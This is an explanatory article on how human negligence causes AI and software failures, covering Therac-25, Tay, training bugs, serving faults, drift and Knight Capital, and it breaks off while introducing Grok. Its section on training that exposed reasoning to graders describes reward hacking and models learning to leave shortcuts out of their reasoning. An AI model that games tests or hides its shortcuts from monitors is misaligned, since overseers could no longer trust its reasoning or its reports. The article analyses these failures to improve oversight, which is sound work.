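# Human negligence as a cause of AI failure: programming errors, poor maintenance, unreviewed updates and unsupervised self-modification

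## What does it mean for an AI system to fail through human negligence?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. According to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, the manufacturer relied on software for much of the safety work that hardware had done in earlier models, and then left software errors out of its safety analysis.

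An AI system fails through human negligence when it does harm, or stops doing its job, because the people responsible for it wrote faulty code, maintained it badly, released changes without proper review, let it change itself unsupervised, or saw warning signs and did not act. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, count the Therac-25 among AI failures, although it contained no machine learning, because some ordinary software is close enough to AI to show how AI may fail.

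### Errors and failures

Scott and Yampolskiy adopt Leveson's distinction between an error and a failure. An error is a standing condition, such as a wrong line of code or a missing check, while a failure is an event in which the system does not perform its expected function at a given time and under given conditions.

An error can exist for years without producing a failure. The software error that contributed to Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, was also in an earlier model, the Therac-20. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that the error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because that machine had hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam when the equipment is in an unsafe state. On the Therac-25, software checks had replaced many of those interlocks.

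People can therefore be negligent by carelessly making an error, or by removing or never building the safeguards that keep errors from causing failures. Because almost all complex software contains errors, the lack of safeguards is often the more serious lapse.

### Agency, preventability and stage

Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures partly by human agency, meaning the degree of human intention behind them. They distinguish four levels:

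- An **accidental** failure is one that nobody foresaw and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.
- A **negligent** failure is one that nobody foresaw, but that someone could, and perhaps should, have foreseen.
- An **intentional** failure is one that a person caused deliberately but without malice. One of their examples is Uber's display of customers' locations and identities on a screen at a launch party.
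- A **malicious** failure starts with a person who means harm, as when hackers made hire scooters display obscene messages.

The definition of negligence covers only failures that people did not foresee, so it leaves out an engineer who sees a failure coming and lets it happen without setting out to cause it. People would ordinarily call this negligence too. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, since people often see the signs of a failure without concluding that it will happen.

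Preventability is a separate, independent scale with four levels: trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, and unpreventable. For example, a typo in a game-playing agent's code made it much too easy to beat, and Scott and Yampolskiy classified the case as both accidental and trivially preventable. They also record the stage of a product's life at which the problem arose: concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning. Engineers often assert that an error costs ten times more to fix at each successive stage.

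Scott and Yampolskiy tell readers not to connect these labels with legal definitions, and courts apply their own test. They also concede that grading agency and preventability is partly subjective, as two of their codings show. They coded a failure as accidental when systems at Apple misidentified a man as a thief and police arrested him. They coded another as negligent when a Chinese traffic system mistook a photograph of a woman on the side of a bus for a jaywalker, although they judged that mistake harder to prevent than the one at Apple.

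### The Therac-25: a negligent failure

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position while the beam ran at X-ray strength, the patient received a very high dose. Leveson calls this the basic hazard of machines with two modes.

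The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had good reason to know of this hazard, since the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the new machine, AECL relied on the computer both to position the turntable and to check its position. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

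On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected the entry and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation did not explain. Its dose display showed 6 of the 202 requested units delivered. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The display had shown a low dose because the beam overwhelmed the detectors. The patient died five months later.

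AECL had already modified the machines after an overdose at Hamilton in 1985, and had then received a report of a radiation injury at Yakima, Washington, which it did not investigate. It believed the modification had made the machines 100,000 times safer. Yet the Tyler hospital's physicist recalled AECL staff telling him they knew of no overexposures.

The label "negligent" fits AECL here, but not the operator. She could not have foreseen the overdose, because her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms", harmless malfunctions were common, and the screen indicated an underdose. AECL could have foreseen it, and the precaution was known, because the Therac-20 already had hardware safeguards. AECL added them to the Therac-25 after the recall. This judgment still calls for some caution, because no official body ever investigated the accidents and knowledge of how AECL developed the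 software is incomplete. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming a single software error when management, testing and the handling of accident reports all contributed.

### Tay: accidental or negligent?

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting racist messages within a day of its release in March 2016. Scott and Yampolskiy classified this failure as accidental, though preventable with some difficulty. Their view has some support, because Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and the company attributed the outcome to a coordinated attack on one vulnerability.

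Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) disagree in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They had argued in 2008 that not knowing how a learning program will behave does not excuse the people who deploy it. They argue that even if developers cannot predict a particular behaviour, they can predict that unexpected behaviour will occur, and should reduce the risk before release. They consider human monitoring of the bot, especially in its first 24 hours, the professional minimum. MIT Technology Review reported other simple precautions, including a filter for words such as "genocide" and a bar on repeating users' comments.

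Most of these proposals came after the event, and in hindsight events look easier to foresee than they were. In an experiment described in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, participants judged whether a city should take precautions against a flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of those who did not know the outcome thought the city should hire staff to tend a bridge through the winter, compared with 56.9% of those who knew a flood had followed. The second figure includes a group whose materials the researchers had designed to reduce the effect of hindsight.

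This objection doesn't apply to the 2008 warning, which appeared eight years before Tay. But the warning was general, and whether Tay's failure was predictable depends on how generally one describes it. Few people could have predicted which users would attack Tay or how, but it was much easier to predict that strangers on the internet would feed abuse to a program that learned from them.

If applied without limit, Miller and colleagues' argument would make every failure of a learning system negligent, because some surprise is always foreseeable. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, people bear some responsibility for almost all "computer problems", and too much effort goes into finding scapegoats. Neumann says in *Computer-Related Risks* that nobody can foresee every potential disaster. A workable reading of "could have foreseen" must therefore specify who could have foreseen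 the failure, given what they knew at the time, and what prevention would have cost them. On that reading, Tay's failure looks more negligent than accidental. Specialists had described this kind of failure in print, and a company of Microsoft's size could have afforded people to watch one chatbot for a day.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

People could make mistakes in the Therac-25's hardware, code and procedures. A current AI product, such as a customer-service assistant built on a language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text), has more parts, and different people often maintain them.

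| Part | What it is | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a trained model that determine its behaviour and that training sets | An engineer releases the wrong version |
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Staff collect too few examples of some group of people |
| Reward signal | The score that training pushes a model to raise | A programmer's formula gives points for the wrong thing |
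| System prompt | Standing written instructions that the operator gives a language model before any user speaks to it | An employee adds a sentence and nobody tests it |
| Harness | The ordinary software around a model that feeds it text, tools and memory and carries out its actions | A developer gives the model access to files it does not need |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on servers and return its output to users | A configuration change garbles some of the answers |

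An agent is a model combined with a harness that lets it act through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files.

In training by reward, a program, another model or a human judge scores each output the model produces. This score is the reward signal. A training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The model ends up doing whatever scores well, which may differ from what its developers wanted. If the score counts closed customer complaints, a model may learn to close complaints without resolving them. Scott and Yampolskiy describe an older example from simulated evolution, a related method that keeps the designs with the best scores. Researchers scored virtual creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for runners and walkers, but got tall, rigid creatures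 that gained speed by falling over.

An update is any change to a system's weights, system prompt, harness, data or serving software. Change review means the checks and approvals an update must pass before release. A regression test, for example, checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. Leveson cites the lack of regression testing as evidence that AECL tested the Therac-25 poorly. In a staged release, the operator gives an update to a small share of users first and releases it to more users only if no fault appears. A rollback returns the system to its previous version, which helps only if the operator has kept that version and notices the problem.

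Self-modification and drift are changes that do not come from a developer's update. In self-modification, a system changes its own weights, memory, instructions or code. In drift, a model gradually fits the world it is used in less well, which can happen even when the system itself stays the same.

### Maintenance as a long-recognised cause

Faulty updates caused problems long before machine learning was widely used. Scott and Yampolskiy reproduce a list of ten sources of computer risk from Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1995). The list has an entry for evolution, maintenance, faulty upgrades and decommissioning, separate from design flaws, program bugs and natural causes. Scott and Yampolskiy's own stages have no equivalent, so a bad upgrade has to be classified under "operation" or "development".

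*Illustrative Risks to the Public* (Neumann, 2015), an index of reported cases, gives improper maintenance and upgrades their own code letter and lists them among the causes that involve "human foibles". In one entry, half of Norway's banks went offline for a week after a wrong keystroke during an upgrade erased a data warehouse. In a 1999 supplement, Neumann describes a failure in November 1996 at the telephone company Bell Atlantic, where an operating-system upgrade apparently disabled the directory-assistance database. For several hours, 60% of the company's 2,000 operators had to look up numbers in printed directories. The company seems to have solved the problem by removing the upgrade.

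In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, Kuhn (1997) measured how much such mistakes matter. He analysed reports of large US telephone outages from April 1992 to March 1994, weighting each outage by its length and the number of customers affected. Software bugs accounted for 2% of the weighted downtime. Mistakes by company staff in handling software, such as mismatched versions, wrong data entry and botched upgrade procedures, accounted for 7%. The ratio may not hold for other systems, because the telephone network was unusually well engineered, with about half of the software in its switches devoted to detecting and correcting errors. But it does show that careless handling can cause failures even when the code is good.

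### What machine learning adds

Learning systems also have behaviour that nobody wrote line by line. Miller and colleagues note that when conventional software fails, someone on the development team can usually trace the fault to a piece of code and correct it. A neural network's behaviour comes from weights set during training, and even competent developers do not understand those weights the way they understand code.

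An early form of the problem appeared in the 1970s and 1980s in adaptive controllers, devices that steer a machine while continually re-estimating a mathematical model of it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "bursting", in which a controller would work well for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then recover. During the calm period, the controller's input varied too little to determine the coefficients of its model, so they drifted. The oscillation then varied the input enough for the controller to correct them. Designers could not predict bursting because it appeared only once the controller was running the real machine.

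Learning systems also develop faults that cause no crash. Customers notice at once when a telephone exchange fails, but a model with bad weights or a damaged system prompt usually keeps answering fluently and at normal speed. One case that Scott and Yampolskiy classify as negligent is a model that graded how much New York City teachers contributed to their pupils' progress. It gave every teacher a score, but the scores turned out to be essentially random, and only checking the scores themselves could reveal this.

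## How do programming errors change what an AI system does?

A wrong sign in the code that trains a model can go unnoticed until training ends, or for longer, whereas the same mistake in a payroll program produces negative wages that someone reports on payday. Training code does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and it still runs when those numbers are wrong. The score can rise as usual and the charts can look normal even though the finished model will behave differently.

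Training can also partly hide a mistake. If a programmer forgets to rescale the images in a data set, the model usually adapts to the badly scaled numbers and ends up somewhat less accurate than it could have been. The programmer can't detect the loss from the accuracy figure, because nobody knew beforehand what it should be. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* makes a similar point about language models. Training pushes a model to look good in general, and this pressure can hide a fault that still damages behaviour.

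How hard a programming error is to undo depends on where it occurs. An error in training code changes the model's weights, and correcting the code does not repair a model that has already been trained. An error in serving software corrupts the model's answers without changing its weights, so rolling back the software can remove the error completely.

### A reversed sign in training code

In 2019 a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a model to write the worst text it could (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The team started with GPT-2, a language model tiny by present standards, and trained it to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. Paid workers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. When the code was correct, 5,000 comparisons were enough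 for workers to prefer the trained model's continuation to the original model's for 88% of test passages.

A reward model is an unreliable target by itself, because some strings of words score well and mean nothing. The team showed this in a trial that used a simpler scorer and no safeguard, where the model wrote phrases such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In their main experiments they therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from normal text:

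R = r − β × ln(p / q)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, p is the probability the model being trained assigns to that text, and q is the probability the original model assigned to it. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is zero when p equals q. The original model almost never produced gibberish, so q is tiny for gibberish, and a model that starts to produce it receives a large penalty.

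While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The resulting model was optimised for negative sentiment but still produced natural language. They do not describe the faulty lines of code, but the outcome is consistent with one reversal of the whole score R and another of the penalty inside it, which would have cancelled out and left the penalty working as usual.

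In an invented example, β is 0.1 and training makes a fluent sentence 10 times more probable, so the penalty is 0.1 × ln(10), or about 0.2. If the original model would have produced a certain piece of gibberish once in 10³⁰ attempts and the new model would produce it once in 10⁵, its probability has increased by a factor of 10²⁵ and the penalty is about 5.8. The highest score in each of the last three columns is in bold.

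| Text | r | Penalty | Correct code: r − penalty | Whole score reversed: −r + penalty | Whole score and penalty reversed: −r − penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 0.2 | **1.8** | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 0.2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | **2.8** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 5.8 | −5.8 | **5.8** | −5.8 |

A single reversal turns the penalty into a bonus for straying, so gibberish earns the most reward. When both are reversed, the most rewarded text is fluent but is what the workers liked least. The workers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative and never to choose them, so those passages had the lowest scores. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

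The problem was obvious from the output, but the researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They later suggested that any worker should have been able to stop the run. Drops in the quality of the workers' judgments were also often noticed late, in some cases well after a run was complete.

This failure was negligent because reversed signs are among the most familiar programming mistakes. A regression test that checked whether a cheerful sentence scored higher than an abusive one would have caught the bug before the run began.

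A test of that kind has limits, because some bad results come from correct code. In the same project, a model the team trained to summarise news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time, even though the code had no bug. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, probably because copied text is easy to check.

### Penalties that reach a model's reasoning

The OpenAI bug was visible in the model's output. Several errors that companies reported in 2026 were harder to notice because they may have changed what a model disclosed about its own work.

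Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it or check it with automated monitors for signs of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In a programming task, for example, a model may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers generally try to keep the reasoning out of the reward signal, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce it regardless of how it behaves.

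Suppose a model's program earns 1 point for passing its tests, and a grader deducts 1 point if it sees evidence of a shortcut. If the grader reads the model's reasoning, a shortcut that the model mentions earns 0 points, and one that it leaves out may earn 1. An honest attempt that fails the tests also earns 0. Training therefore favours shortcuts that the model does not mention. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as some attempts happen to leave the shortcut out and score higher.

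*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

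If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A person who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the model's reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. However, the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect in full-scale training is uncertain.

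Anthropic made a similar mistake in models it did deploy. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task). The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of its training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, was also exposed, but the cause seems to have been unclear priorities at the company rather than faulty code.

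Redwood Research argues that checks requiring little effort would have found the larger error. Anyone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward function, and knew to look for exposed reasoning, would very likely have seen some. When 8% of inputs contain the fault, the chance that 100 random ones all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For the smaller error, 100 inputs would have had at most about a 1% chance of including a faulty one. A better check for that error is an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and measures whether the score changes.

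Redwood Research, an outside group, estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It speculates that things went wrong inside Anthropic because many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

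OpenAI built an automated detector, which found that some of the company's past training runs had accidentally graded the models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this affected 1.5% of training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the models' reasoning revealed misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its later model GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

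OpenAI's main evidence was that the graders' access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and that a general measure of how informative the reasoning was stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also repeated the training and found that this measure did not change.

In its review, Redwood Research mostly accepts this reasoning but points out that OpenAI's two measures could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning that subject without changing the rest of its reasoning, and both measures would barely change. The reviewer tentatively puts the chance that the training suppressed evidence of this kind at 3%. If it did, developers could miss signs of bad behaviour in current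 models, and later models that learn from these models' outputs could also learn to leave such evidence out.

The general danger was already known, since the companies were trying to keep their models' reasoning away from the graders, with the apparent exception of Anthropic at the time of Opus 4. Anthropic's larger error looks the most negligent, because the smaller one in Opus 4.6 was a specific warning. Redwood Research says the company should have changed its process after noticing the smaller error. But it also notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not depend much on their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

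### Three faults in serving software

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. The company's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces the complaints to three separate faults in its serving software.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Engineers released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on most platforms by 16 September |
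| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Engineers rolled back the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests to servers being prepared for requests of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Those servers gave worse answers to the short requests. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

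About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low fault rate affects many people when each of them sends many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind of server. But the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people had a series of bad answers while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

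On 25 August engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the context. A few people who asked questions in English received answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

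The compiler fault also affected the choice of the next token, and it began with an attempt to fix a different problem. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model was set to always choose it, and they added a workaround.

They later traced the loss to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some later steps to 32 bits to make them faster. The 16-bit format stores 0.4012 and 0.4008 as the same number, for instance, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Different parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

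In late August 2025 the engineers released code to correct the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault. The servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and it should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. If the model gave "Paris" a 90% probability of being the next word, "Paris" could disappear from the list of candidates, leaving the model to choose among much worse words.

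Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault because its appearance depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had its engineers make spot checks, and used staged releases. These checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token in the middle of an answer may not change the final result.

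Benchmark scores also vary by chance. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a fault-free model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. Its score will typically vary by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If a fault affected 0.8% of the answers and made them all wrong, the average score would fall by about 0.6 points, and the test would be very unlikely to reveal the fault.

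By 31 August the problem was much larger, but Anthropic was not yet continuously running quality evaluations on the systems that served its users. The early complaints had looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

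Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also replaced the approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

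Misrouting was probably the easiest of these faults to foresee. Anthropic knew it had two kinds of server, and an automatic check that each request's length matched its server type could have raised an alarm on the first day. Strange characters in English answers are also easy to detect, and Anthropic later added a test for them. A company could reasonably have failed to foresee the exact configuration error, but it should have known to check for garbled text.

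The compiler fault comes closest to an accident. Another company's engineers maintained the compiler, the fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the people who exposed it were trying to make the system more accurate. But they had known for eight months that this part of the system could lose the most probable token. That was a good reason to test for the same symptom across many batch sizes before removing the workaround, although testing might still have missed a fault this erratic.

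### Studies of fault types

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues classified programming faults across many projects in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. They built their categories from real cases because they considered the field too immature for an existing list to fit it.

Researchers read 1,059 posts and problem reports from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also interviewed 20 developers, then asked 21 others which of the faults they had met in their own work. The final list has 92 types of fault in five broad groups. Some concern the structure of the model, others its training, and others the shape of the data that goes into it.

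Other researchers have since used this list to sort smaller collections of faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) concerns mutants, which are faults that researchers insert into a program on purpose in order to test it. For comparison, the study includes a set of real faults containing 25 defects:

| Type of defect | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 7 | 28% |
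| Activation function, which shapes the output of each layer of the network | 5 | 20% |
| Type or general properties of the model | 3 | 12% |
| Missing preparation of the training data | 3 | 12% |
| Loss function, the measure of error that training reduces | 2 | 8% |
| Five other types, with one defect each | 5 | 20% |

Many of these defects could let a program run to the end. For example, if the learning rate, which sets how far the training program moves the weights at each step, is somewhat too high or too low, the program finishes without an error message but produces a worse model. Input data of the wrong shape, which often stops a program immediately, accounted for only one of the 25.

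The shares do not show how common each type of fault is in practice, because the researchers selected these cases for an experiment. The shares also depend on the counting method. When *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) applies the categories, it counts each changed part of a program as a separate fault, even if all the changes belong to one correction.

Collections that start from posts and problem reports have another bias, because developers ask for help only with faults they have noticed. These collections therefore probably under-represent silent errors like the ones at Google and Anthropic. The counts also do not weight each fault by the harm it did, whereas Kuhn weighted telephone outages this way. A reversed sign that ruins one overnight experiment counts the same as a routing error that affects thousands of users for a month.

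## What goes wrong when a deployed AI system is badly maintained?

A system that worked at release can fail later even if nobody writes more faulty code. Its maintainers may neglect the model as the world changes, leave old code or instructions where they can still run, or install fixes too quickly to test them.

### Neglect: how models drift

Drift is a change in the mix of cases that reach the model (input drift) or in the right answer for the same input (concept drift).

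Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict whether each patient will wait more than 30 minutes. The figures below are invented, and the model's weights are the same in every row.

| Situation | Share of visits that are routine | Accuracy on routine visits | Accuracy on emergencies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Input drift: a nearby emergency department closes and its patients come here | 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
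| Concept drift: a second X-ray room makes many slow routine visits quick | 90% | 75% | 70% | 74.5% |

Staff could notice the input drift by counting emergencies. Concept drift leaves the inputs looking normal, so staff can detect it only by comparing predictions with outcomes. A hospital learns the true waiting time within hours, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

To find out how common this kind of decline is, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated thousands of deployments. They took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model, including a linear regression and a neural network. In each simulation they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They then calculated

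E = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at release)

The mean squared error is the average of the squared prediction errors. If a model's predictions are off by 10 minutes at release and by 20 minutes a year later, E, the ratio of the later mean squared error to the one at release, is 400/100, or 4.

The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though all of them had predicted well at release and the researchers had excluded datasets with sudden changes. Some models declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, so anyone who watched only the typical error would have missed the problem.

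Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data can trigger this ageing but do not fully explain it. On one dataset, for example, the neural network began to fail after a year while the linear regression remained accurate. But a fixed model's average error can rise only by chance if neither the inputs nor their relation to the right answers changes. More likely, small changes in the data, some of them not visible in a chart of the outcome, increase some models' errors much more than others'. On either view, operators need to measure a model's errors as well as watch its inputs.

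The 91% figure comes from small models that predict numbers, so it should not be applied to today's language models, which can become outdated in a more obvious way. For example, a customer-service assistant may keep quoting last year's returns policy until someone gives it the new one.

An operator can be negligent if it fails to check how changes in the world affect its AI system, even though nobody is to blame for the changes themselves. Vela and colleagues say that practitioners commonly assume a model needs no further updates once it has reached the required quality. An operator that compares a sample of predictions with real outcomes every month can catch a decline in quality without predicting when it will happen.

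Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy, but it also changes the model's behaviour in other ways. When researchers retrained a hospital model on different periods, patients' average age and gender sometimes raised its predicted waiting time, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. A model that passed a fairness check at release may therefore fail it after retraining.

### Leftovers: hidden technical debt

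Technical debt is the extra future work created by taking shortcuts in software now. Like financial debt, it can be sensible to take on, but it grows if neglected. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, argued that learning systems accumulate this debt especially easily. They have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that arise from how models, data and programs fit together. The debt is hidden because an engineer who inspects one program at a time may not see these problems.

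One source of technical debt is the dead code path, a part of a program that nobody uses but that can still run. Engineers often test an idea by adding a branch to the live program, with a switch to turn it on. Each branch is easy to add, but 10 on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow more than a million, so nobody can test them all.

Another problem is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the model's maintainers knowing. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives each payment a score, and another team starts phoning every customer whose payment scores above 0.4. If the fraud team, unaware of the calls, retrains the model and typical scores fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the calls almost stop.

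Sculley and colleagues describe a more general problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to use its inputs in combination, so changing one can alter the effect of all the others. Even correcting a faulty input can make the model's predictions worse. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings learns to allow for the error, and when someone repairs the thermometer, the model's predictions become two degrees too low. Anthropic's engineers had a related problem in August 2025, when they removed a workaround and exposed a fault it had been masking.

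The engineers base their argument on their experience at Google rather than on measurements, and they concede that technical debt has no strict metric. Two well-documented failures show how much harm something left over in a system can do.

#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces Knight's failure, which involved no machine learning, to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

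The code, called Power Peg, was part of a program that divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

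In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused a yes/no marker that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. Staff installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

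On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending new orders to the market because it did not register that the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error description "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

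Engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the marker kept arriving, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it.

This failure was plainly negligent. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a control that might have limited the damage whatever the cause. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

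Sculley and colleagues cite Knight as a famous example of the danger of dead experimental code. Power Peg was a retired function rather than an experiment, but the danger is the same.

#### Grok, July 2025

Leftover instructions can do similar harm in a language model. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Changes to its system prompt had already caused trouble that February and May.

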